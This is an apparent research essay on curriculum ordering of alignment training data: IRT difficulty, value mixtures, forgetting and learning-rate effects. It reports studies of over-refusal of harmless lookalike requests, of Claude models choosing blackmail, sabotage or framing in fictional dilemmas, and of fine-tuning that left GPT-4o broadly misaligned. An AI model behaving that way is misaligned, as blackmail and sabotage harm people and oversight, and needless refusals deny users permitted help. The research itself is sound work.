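Weighting items by discrimination has nearly the opposite effect, because it gives less weight to values on which current models agree. A calibration normally rescales the crowd's abilities to a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that before rescaling every item has a slope of 1, and the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 2 on strictness and 0.5 on honesty. After separate calibrations, the strictness items have $a = 2$ and the honesty items $a = 0.5$. At a pass probability of one half, Fisher information is $a^2/4$, so a strictness item has 16 times the information of an honesty item. This difference arises only because the crowd varies less in honesty, not because the honesty items are worse.

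In the extreme case, all models agree on an item and it drops out of the analysis. Stewart and colleagues set aside the three refusal datasets that nearly every model passed, because only scores on HarmBench still varied enough to analyse. That is sensible for comparing models, but a builder who chose training data the same way would lose most of the plain refusal examples and keep a dataset in which a quarter of the items concern copyright.

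Tests built by selecting items from a pool can also neglect a value. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a 25-item truthfulness test whose ranking of models correlated at 0.73 with the ranking on TruthfulQA. When they spread 25 items over all eight benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.60.

Combining both rules would make the mixture harder to predict. A builder who removed low-discrimination items and sorted the rest by difficulty would lose many of the values that models already share, and would begin with the easier items from values on which models differ.

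### Whether this is a distortion

The case against a single difficulty order can be set out in five steps:

1. Items for different values differ in average difficulty for the crowd.
2. Sorting by difficulty therefore changes each value's share of the data as training proceeds.
3. The trainee's behaviour follows the mixture it is currently training on.
4. The differences in difficulty largely reflect what current developers already train for.
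5. An easy-first order therefore gives some values priority for reasons unrelated to their importance.

The second step is arithmetic, and the first and fourth have reasonable evidence behind them. The third is less certain. Bhatia and colleagues found that DPO on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF barely changed models' stances, because the better and worse responses usually expressed similar values and differed mainly in style. When they built pairs with opposing stances, DPO had a much larger effect. Training a model to support immigration raised its probability of a supportive answer by 0.53 if it already leaned that way, while training it to oppose immigration only partly changed its stance. So the order should matter most when the pairs differ clearly in values.

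Random order isn't neutral either. If 5% of a dataset concerns one value, that value gets about 5% of every batch, whether or not anyone thinks this is the right share. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues make a similar point about combined safety scores, which always involve a choice about how to weigh different outcomes. But in a shuffled run, the builder can find the weights by counting labels and change them by adding data, whereas in a sorted run the weights change from stage to stage and depend on which models were used to estimate difficulty.

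Another reply is that simple cases may be a sound basis for hard ones, since a model might need to recognise harm before it can learn the exceptions. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) supports this, finding that introducing safety measures earlier in pretraining led to better compliance with harmless requests. But a pretraining corpus is mostly ordinary text, which is very different from a first stage full of refusals.

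Lu and colleagues succeeded with nearly the reverse approach. Before any refusal training, they trained the model to separate its internal representations of 250 lookalikes from those of 500 harmful prompts. Ordinary refusal training then produced less over-refusal while keeping its safety benefits. This suggests that teaching a model to distinguish the two kinds of prompt first can work better than starting with the easy cases alone.

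*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also found that training order matters. Teaching models to refuse unsafe requests before teaching them to decline questions beyond their knowledge substantially reduced their general capability, while the reverse order preserved it.

Ending with a stage on the full mixture is the most practical reply, but it restores the original proportions only for that stage, and the run as a whole can still be unbalanced. Under the root schedule, which makes all the data available halfway through, harmful requests would make up about 42% of the examples seen over the run and lookalikes 25%. Kumar and colleagues' growing pool reaches the full dataset only at the end, so the figures would be 50% and 16%. A single sorted pass uses every item once, but the learning rate usually falls during training. If it falls steadily to zero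 and each example is weighted by the learning rate, the shares are again 50% and 16%. Whether a balanced final stage can undo the early imbalance depends on how long the early effects last.

On this evidence, the argument is fairly strong when applied to supervised training on refusals, especially in short runs, and weaker when applied to DPO on ordinary preference pairs.

### Ways to keep the mixture balanced

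The simplest remedy is to sort within each value and take the easiest third of every list for the first stage. Each value's share then stays constant across stages, but the stages overlap in difficulty, so the trainee no longer meets every easy item before any hard one. In the invented dataset, the lookalikes in the first stage would have an average difficulty of 0.24, while the harmful requests held back until the last stage would average −0.24.

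Sorting by difficulty within each value, instead of across the whole dataset, may sacrifice little. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) compared easy-first curricula with uniform sampling on deductive reasoning and found no consistent difference across datasets, models and training methods. On safety data, Kumar and colleagues' fixed easy-first order reduced harmful responses by about 4 points, but nobody has tested whether sorting within each value would preserve that gain.

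Sorting within values also requires a label for every item. Cohere's developers needed only two labels for Command A, one for examples where the model should refuse and one for examples where it should answer, so that they could balance the two separately. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a much finer method, in which a language model estimates, for each of 66 values, the probability that a judge committed to that value would prefer response A, prefer response B or have no preference. The same pair can therefore count towards several values, which is realistic but means it no longer belongs on a single list.

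Quotas are more flexible because they set only a minimum for each value. If at least 200 of the 1,000 items in the first stage must be lookalikes, and the builder chooses the rest by difficulty, the stage holds 597 harmful requests, 203 truthfulness questions and 200 lookalikes. Choosing the minimum requires a judgement about values, which IRT doesn't provide. Small groups also cause repetition. With only 50 lookalikes, a quota of 200 would use each of them four times in one stage.

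Soviany (2020), in *Curriculum Learning with Diversity for Supervised Computer Vision Tasks*, faced the same problem with images, where some kinds of object are harder to recognise and an easy-first order leaves them until late. Forcing every class to appear equally often would have distorted the dataset, so he used a softer rule that gives each image the sampling weight

$$w = \big[\,1 - \alpha\,d\,e^{-\gamma t} - (1-\alpha)\,v\,e^{-\gamma t}\,\big]^k.$$

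Here $t$ is the training step, $d$ is the image's difficulty, and $v$ is how often training has already used the image's classes, with $d$ and $v$ both scaled from −1 to 1. Soviany set $\alpha = 0.5$ and $k = 5$. At the start, an easy image with $d = -0.8$ from the most-used class ($v = 1$) has a weight of 0.59, and a fairly hard image with $d = 0.6$ from the least-used class ($v = -1$) has a weight of 2.49. Both weights approach 1 as training continues, at a rate set by $\gamma$. The method beat random order and an ordinary curriculum on two image datasets, but it doesn't guarantee each class a minimum share, so a safety team might still prefer a quota.

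Estimating a separate ability for each value makes the curriculum fit the trainee better. A model without guardrails might have an ability of −2 on harmful requests and 2 on lookalikes. The $b \le \theta$ rule would then admit 77 harmful requests and 923 lookalikes. This selection matches what the model can already do but includes few of the refusals it most needs to learn, so the rule still needs a quota. Separate estimates are also noisier. Dividing a sample of 1,000 items among three values raises the smallest possible standard error of each ability from 0.06 to 0.11, and dividing it among 66 values raises it to about 0.5.

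A reinforcement learning curriculum can schedule combinations of value and difficulty instead. *PAC* (2026) schedules three kinds of puzzle at three difficulty levels, which gives nine groups of prompts. After 500 steps, it was within 1.1% of the best competing method on simple and medium puzzles and ahead of it on harder ones. For alignment, the nine groups could be three values at three difficulty levels. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) alternates between fixed dimensions of a grading rubric and does not use difficulty.

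A balanced mixture doesn't remove the conflict between values. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) tested several combinations of safety and general data, and larger safety gains always came with greater losses in general capability. Chen and colleagues therefore change the updates instead. They remove the part of each lookalike prompt's gradient that lies along the main directions of the harmful requests' gradients, and they also train the model to represent the two kinds of prompt differently.

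### Learning curves for each value

A builder can test whether the order affects values by saving checkpoints during training, testing each one on held-out items for every value, and comparing the curves with those from a shuffled run. Scores on lookalikes may improve late in both runs because those items are hard, so only the difference between the runs is evidence about the order.

A sorted run changes both the difficulty of the items and the mixture of values. Four runs on the same data would separate these effects:

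| | Constant mixture of values | Mixture changes as in the IRT order |
|---|---|---|
| Random difficulty within each value | Shuffled run | Mixture-only run |
| Easy items first within each value | Sorted within values | Full IRT order |

In the mixture-only run, the first stage would hold 715 harmful requests, 274 truthfulness questions and 11 lookalikes, but the builder would draw them at random from each group. Comparing this run with the shuffled run would show the effect of the mixture alone.

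The measurements can follow those of Bhatia and colleagues. At each checkpoint, their models gave five answers to each of 550 questions on 11 contested topics, and GPT-4o estimated whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. They recorded how much the average stance changed during training and what fraction of the steps passed before it came within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point. When Llama 3 3B trained on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak after 9% of the steps. Checkpoints at the end of each third would miss such a change. A single pass over 3,000 items in batches of 32 takes 94 steps, so the builder would need to save a checkpoint every few steps at the beginning.

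Pass rates should come from what the model writes, but probabilities can show a change earlier. Lu and colleagues summed the probabilities of a fixed set of refusals, a total that can rise before the model refuses anything outright. For preference pairs, Bhandari and colleagues always measured change from the original model, even when DPO used a newer reference at each stage. Otherwise the measured change would reset to zero at each stage, breaking the curves. They also found that pairs for the same value can move in opposite directions, so easy and hard pairs are worth plotting separately.

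With 500 held-out prompts per value, the difference between two runs has a standard error of up to 3.2 points. A gap of about 6 points would therefore be distinguishable from sampling noise, though differences between random seeds would add further noise. Testing three values at 20 checkpoints gives 60 comparisons, and about three of them would pass that threshold by chance. It would be better to choose one comparison in advance, such as the pass rate on lookalikes at the end of the first third. If the mixture causes over-refusal, that rate should be lower in the mixture-only run than in the shuffled run, and sorting within values should not lower it.

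## Whether what is learned first lasts

Over-refusing for the first hundred training steps does no lasting harm if the finished model behaves like one trained in random order. Whether an early imbalance matters therefore depends on which of four meanings "learned first" has.

| Meaning | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Shown first | Most refusals come in the first third of the run | Count each value's items at each step |
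| Fitted first | The trainee passes held-out harmful requests before it passes lookalikes | Compare learning curves |
| Retained | The finished model refuses more than one trained in random order | Compare final checkpoints |
| Generalised | It also behaves differently in situations unlike the training data | Test it on new kinds of task |

The builder directly controls only what the trainee sees first. *Logic Before Language* (2026) cites studies in which language models acquired skills in a similar order across random seeds, model families and training mixtures. A trainee may therefore learn blunt refusals before subtle ones regardless of how the builder orders the data. A distortion matters most if the finished model retains it or generalises from it, because users use only the finished model, often in situations that the data didn't cover.

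### Two opposed mechanisms

What a model learns first can last because later learning builds on the features it creates. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) call this effect "primacy bias" when it is harmful. They split the training of language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters into two halves. The first half used either English or other data (code, mathematics, German or Finnish), and the second half was mostly English for every model. At every size, models that began with other data had a higher final loss on English. The comparison overstates the effect of order because the English-first models also saw more English in total, although Harwani and Zheng report that each half was largely long enough for training to converge.

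Experiments with small image classifiers show that early training can harm a network's performance even after the network has largely forgotten what it learned. The networks first learned images with random labels, then mostly correctly labelled ones. By the end they had largely forgotten the random labels, but narrow networks still classified the correctly labelled images worse than networks that had started with correct labels. Very wide networks were almost unaffected. An 8-billion-parameter model aligned on a few thousand preference pairs is probably closer to the wide networks, which suggests that its early alignment training would do little harm of this kind.

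Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, looked for lasting effects over much longer runs. They trained models of 14 million to 1 billion parameters on the same 300 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted by a linguistic score such as word frequency. They inferred five phases of training from measurements of their smallest models' weights. These models went through the same phases whatever the data order, but the time they spent in each phase varied with the order.

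The order still left differences in particular skills. On tests of grammar, sorting by the variety of verbs raised final accuracy on one kind of question by about 9 points on average, while sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points. Reversing the verb order removed much of its overall advantage. These effects were largest in small models and had mostly faded at 410 million parameters. Sorting also changed when the models saw code, scientific abstracts and web pages, so Elgaar and Amiri can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject matter. Sorting an alignment dataset by difficulty has the same problem, because it also changes when the model sees examples of different values.

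The opposing mechanism is forgetting, in which later training changes the weights that an earlier lesson depended on. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, give an approximate formula for it. If the first stage ends at a minimum of its loss and the second stage then moves the weights by $\Delta$, the loss on the first stage's data rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2,$$

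where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss and $\rho$ is its largest eigenvalue, which measures how sharp the minimum is. Doubling the distance that the weights move can quadruple the damage. Sharp minima are also easier to leave, and two of the three safety tasks that Ung and colleagues studied ended in sharper minima than the capability tasks did.

### The learning rate decides much of the balance

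A learning rate that falls during training favours early lessons, since later examples move the weights less. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, use a formula for how much each update contributes to the final weights. With AdamW, the usual optimiser, the contribution of step $i$ in a run of $T$ steps is

$$c_i = \eta_i\lambda\prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda),$$

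where $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, a small shrinkage of all the weights at every step. In long pretraining runs the product can shrink early updates to almost nothing. In fine-tuning it hardly matters. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a weight decay of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, it shrinks the first update by at most 0.1%, and each step contributes in proportion to its learning rate. If the rate falls in a straight line to zero, the first third of the run supplies 56% of the total, the middle third 33% and the last third 11%.

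A model can lose what it learned from an update that made a large contribution, because the weights keep changing afterwards and can make the update irrelevant. Bergsma and colleagues therefore measured retention directly by testing finished models on their own training batches, in the order the models had seen them. They then inserted code-heavy text at one of ten positions in a run. The best position was always the one whose batches the finished model retained best. When the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps, that position was before the drop. When the rate fell steadily to zero, it was near the end but not at the very end.

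Changing only the learning rate can change which data order works best. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) continued the pretraining of a 630-million-parameter model on web text and a fixed amount of mathematics. With a constant learning rate, the final loss on mathematics was lowest when all the mathematics came at the end. When the rate fell throughout, introducing the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text worked better. The best combination kept the rate high after the mathematics was introduced and lowered it only in the last 10% to 40% of the period that included mathematics. This held in all 19 of the paper's comparisons.

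*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar interaction. When the learning rate stayed high until the last tenth of training, adding more curated data in that last tenth gave the best benchmark score. But when the rate fell smoothly throughout training, the extra curated data led to a slightly lower score than training without it.

These findings come from general text, code and mathematics. The arithmetic about update sizes applies to any data, but the best positions for items in the training order may not carry over to values. In values training, a harmless request that resembles a harmful one directly contradicts a refusal rule the model has just learned, a conflict that doesn't arise between web text and mathematics. Even so, putting the hard items last under a falling learning rate gives them the smallest updates, and keeping the rate high until they have entered training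 is an easy precaution.

### Repeated passes, adapters and the reference model

When training makes several passes over the data, shuffling the later passes weakens the effect of sorting the first. In a three-pass run where the learning rate falls linearly, the first pass accounts for 56% of the total update size and the two shuffled passes for the other 44%. *Beyond Random Sampling* reports that using a curriculum as a warm-up, followed by random order, can further improve pretraining. If every pass is instead sorted from easy to hard, each one ends with the hardest items, and the model may forget the easy ones.

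Mixing in some of the later data from the start also helps. Harwani and Zheng replaced 30% of updates with batches of the English text that would otherwise come later, which reduced the harm to English in every combination they tested at 1 billion parameters. The equivalent for alignment data is to put some lookalikes in the first stage.

LoRA adapters limit how the weights can change. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank-16 adapter trains 131,072 parameters instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many. An update this small can still greatly change behaviour learned earlier, as the erosion experiments below show. Increasing the rank to 64 made little difference in the main experiment on the order of values.

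Updating the DPO reference model between stages, as Kumar and colleagues' training does, tends to preserve what the trainee learned first. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and a first stage of refusals has lowered a lookalike pair's value of $h(y_w) - h(y_l)$ to −20. If the original model remains the reference, the gradient factor on that pair starts at $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88, so DPO strongly corrects the change. If the trained model becomes the new reference, the factor restarts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 once the pair has gained 20, which only returns the trainee to where it stood before the first stage. With the original reference, the pair would have to gain 40 to reach the same factor.

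### Safety and helpfulness in both orders

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) is the most direct test of training order on value data. It used 144 simulated tasks for an AI agent with tools, such as updating a patient's medication when the request leaves out the dose. A safe agent checks or asks before acting. Plaut trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO and LoRA, either on safety and then helpfulness or in the reverse order, and updated the reference model between stages. Plaut trained each model on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half, using three random splits.

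Plaut defines the persistence of safety as

$$\frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}},$$

where $S$ is the safety score after the training named. If safety training alone gave a score of 2.6 and helpfulness training alone gave 1.4, a model that trained on safety and then helpfulness would need a score of 2.41 for a persistence of 84%.

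That was the average persistence of safety at both values of $\beta$ that Plaut tried. Helpfulness persisted through later safety training at only 11% for one $\beta$ and 4% for the other, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. In either order, the models ended up fairly close to those given safety training alone, so what they were trained on mattered more than when. Both measures would have been high if the first training always lasted, and low if the later training always replaced it.

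The moving reference can't explain the asymmetry, since Plaut used it in both orders. Plaut couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was weak. The models were already much more helpful than safe before any of this training, so they had less to learn about helpfulness.

In *OrthAlign* (2025), by contrast, harmlessness and helpfulness each scored higher when trained last. The method trains the two in separate directions of the weights so that they interfere less. The model's harmless rate was 92.7% when harmlessness came last and 88.1% when it came first. Its win rate for helpfulness was 71.1% when helpfulness came last and 61.9% when it came first. The paper calls the method robust to order because the average of the two scores differs by only 2.3 points between orders, but the individual scores shift by about 5 and 9 points in opposite directions. Another multi-objective method, in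 *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026), averaged 86.3% with harmlessness first and 82.1% with helpfulness first.

Ung and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B forgot safety training more than capability training. They gave the model 100 steps of supervised training on a safety task and 100 on a capability task, in both orders, for nine pairs of tasks. Averaged across their results, accuracy on the safety task fell by 17.9 points when a capability task followed it, and accuracy on the capability task fell by 3.8 points in the reverse order. Raising the learning rate in the second stage increased the forgetting.

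Plaut's results don't necessarily contradict this, because a model can forget the format of a quiz answer without becoming much less safe in conversation. Most of the forgetting happened on two of Ung and colleagues' three safety tasks, which use multiple-choice or yes-no questions about prejudice and toxic statements. On the third, which requires the model to respond gracefully after a safety failure, scores fell by 0.8 to 4.4 points.

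All of these experiments give each value a separate stage. An easy-first order moves gradually from one mixture to another, so the experiments probably show close to the largest effect that such an order could have.

### Later training on unrelated tasks

A builder may also have no control over what comes after alignment training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, took two finished chat models and trained them with rank-16 LoRA on code, summaries of German news and science questions, in all six orders. None of these data concern safety. Before training, Mistral 7B complied with 52.1% of harmful requests from HarmBench and Llama 3 8B with 5.8%. Compliance rose in every order, and grouping the results by the final task gives these averages:

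| Final task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 62.5% | 22.1% |
| German summaries | 68.2% | 30.9% |
| Science questions | 75.4% | 47.7% |

Science questions raised Llama's compliance to only 10.4% when they came first, so their effect depended on what the model had already learned. The same training also reduced Llama's refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard's harmless requests from 72.4% to an average of 12.3%. Later training might therefore undo an over-strict early lesson, but it could also undo much of the model's safety.

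The usual defence is replay, which mixes some old examples into the new data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, with helpful answers, to each task's 5,000 examples. Across three of the orders, Mistral's compliance with harmful requests fell to 1.0%, but its refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. In this case, preserving the early lesson made the imbalance worse, even though harmless lookalikes made up 30% of the replayed examples. Using equal numbers of both kinds in a related method reduced over-refusal by 11 to 15 points compared with the original mixture, but increased harmful compliance by 1 to 6 points.

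The researchers also tried keeping the trainee's output probabilities close to the original model's on the same prompts, instead of training on the replayed answers. This held both rates near their starting values, at 46.7% and 18.1%. It is a good choice when the early behaviour is worth keeping, but it would also preserve a distortion.

Safety training doesn't always protect a model from the effects of later training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning on incorrect answers made a version of GPT-4o broadly misaligned to about the same degree whether or not it had first learned to refuse harmful requests.

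Early lessons often survive the later stages of a developer's own pipeline. Google DeepMind tested versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had received only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and their results on safety, over-refusal and cheating were very similar to those of the production versions. The stances that Bhatia and colleagues' models learned in supervised fine-tuning also survived DPO on standard preference pairs. But an early lesson can easily survive a later stage that does little to counter it. Lookalikes late in a sorted run do counter early refusals, so these results probably overstate how well an early bias would last there.

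### Narrow lessons and broad ones

A model can retain a lesson and still fail to apply it in new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) studied this by putting Claude, Anthropic's language model, in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases.

They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses to such dilemmas with instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed those instructions before training. In these responses, the assistant still declined the unethical option but also discussed its reasons. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of this kind, with 85 million tokens, lowered it to about 1%.

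Training directly on cases like the test did little to improve behaviour elsewhere, as measured by separate automated audits. A set of only 3 million tokens, in which a user faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice, improved test results about as much as the 85-million-token set and did better on the audits. In another experiment, training on stories of AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution documents were general and lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

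This is a problem for any curriculum that sorts prompts by IRT difficulty, because difficulty doesn't measure what the trainee learns from a prompt. The crowd answers each dilemma without seeing the training response, so $b$ is the same whether that response simply avoids the unethical option or explains why it is wrong. Yet one of these responses taught a much broader lesson than the other.

Kutasov and colleagues didn't vary the order of their stages, but Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing early influence in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents about a set of intended values before alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had seen first. This is the clearest evidence from value data that early training can shape what a model learns later. However, these documents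 explained principles, and a few hundred blunt refusals may not have the same influence.

### Surface rules from easy items

Plain refusals could instead teach a surface rule, such as refusing whenever a prompt contains a violent or criminal word. In the easiest third of the invented dataset, that rule would give the right decision on 715 of the 726 items that call for either refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless lookalike. A model that starts with the easy items would therefore get almost no training signal to learn anything subtler. In the full dataset, the rule would be right on only half of the items of these two kinds.

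As the trainee improves, its loss also produces smaller updates. In supervised training, the gradient on a response shrinks with $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the trainee already gives it. Once the keyword rule has raised $p$ to 0.98 on harmful requests, the gradient is only 2% of its original size, and the trainee may never learn what makes the requests harmful. Harwani and Zheng cite earlier studies in which networks learned simple patterns first and the dominant patterns suppressed other useful ones.

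Hard items give a stronger training signal than easy ones. If the trainee gives the helpful answer to a lookalike a probability of only 0.02, the signal from that example is 49 times as strong as from a harmful request that it already refuses. A few lookalikes could therefore weaken the rule quickly if the learning rate is still high enough. Some evidence suggests that later stages can refine a coarse lesson. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) found that examples of harmless compliance in the prompt made OLMo 3.1 32B more likely to comply with harmful requests when tested after supervised fine-tuning, but not when tested after the DPO stage that followed.

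Still, the trainee might correct the rule by memorising exceptions. It could learn that killing a computer process is fine but keep refusing to explain how to shoot a portrait. Kordi and colleagues found that training on easy questions carries over poorly to hard ones, which makes a lasting gap plausible, but their data had right answers and no conflict between values. Difficult items can also teach narrow lessons. Kutasov and colleagues' dilemmas were difficult, and training on them directly still generalised badly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that many kinds of narrow training leave strong biases in a model's internal activity. Lessons may be narrow because they lack contrasting cases or reasons, a lack that only sometimes coincides with low difficulty.

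A developer could separate these explanations by giving a sorted run and a shuffled run the same shuffled final stage. The test prompts should include harmless lookalikes with trigger words that never appear in training, and harmful requests with no trigger words. If the sorted model answers familiar lookalikes as well as the shuffled one but refuses more of the unfamiliar ones, it has learned exceptions from the hard items without replacing the rule it learned first. If the two models match on every kind of prompt after the final stage, the early rule has been overwritten, and the order affected only the course of training.
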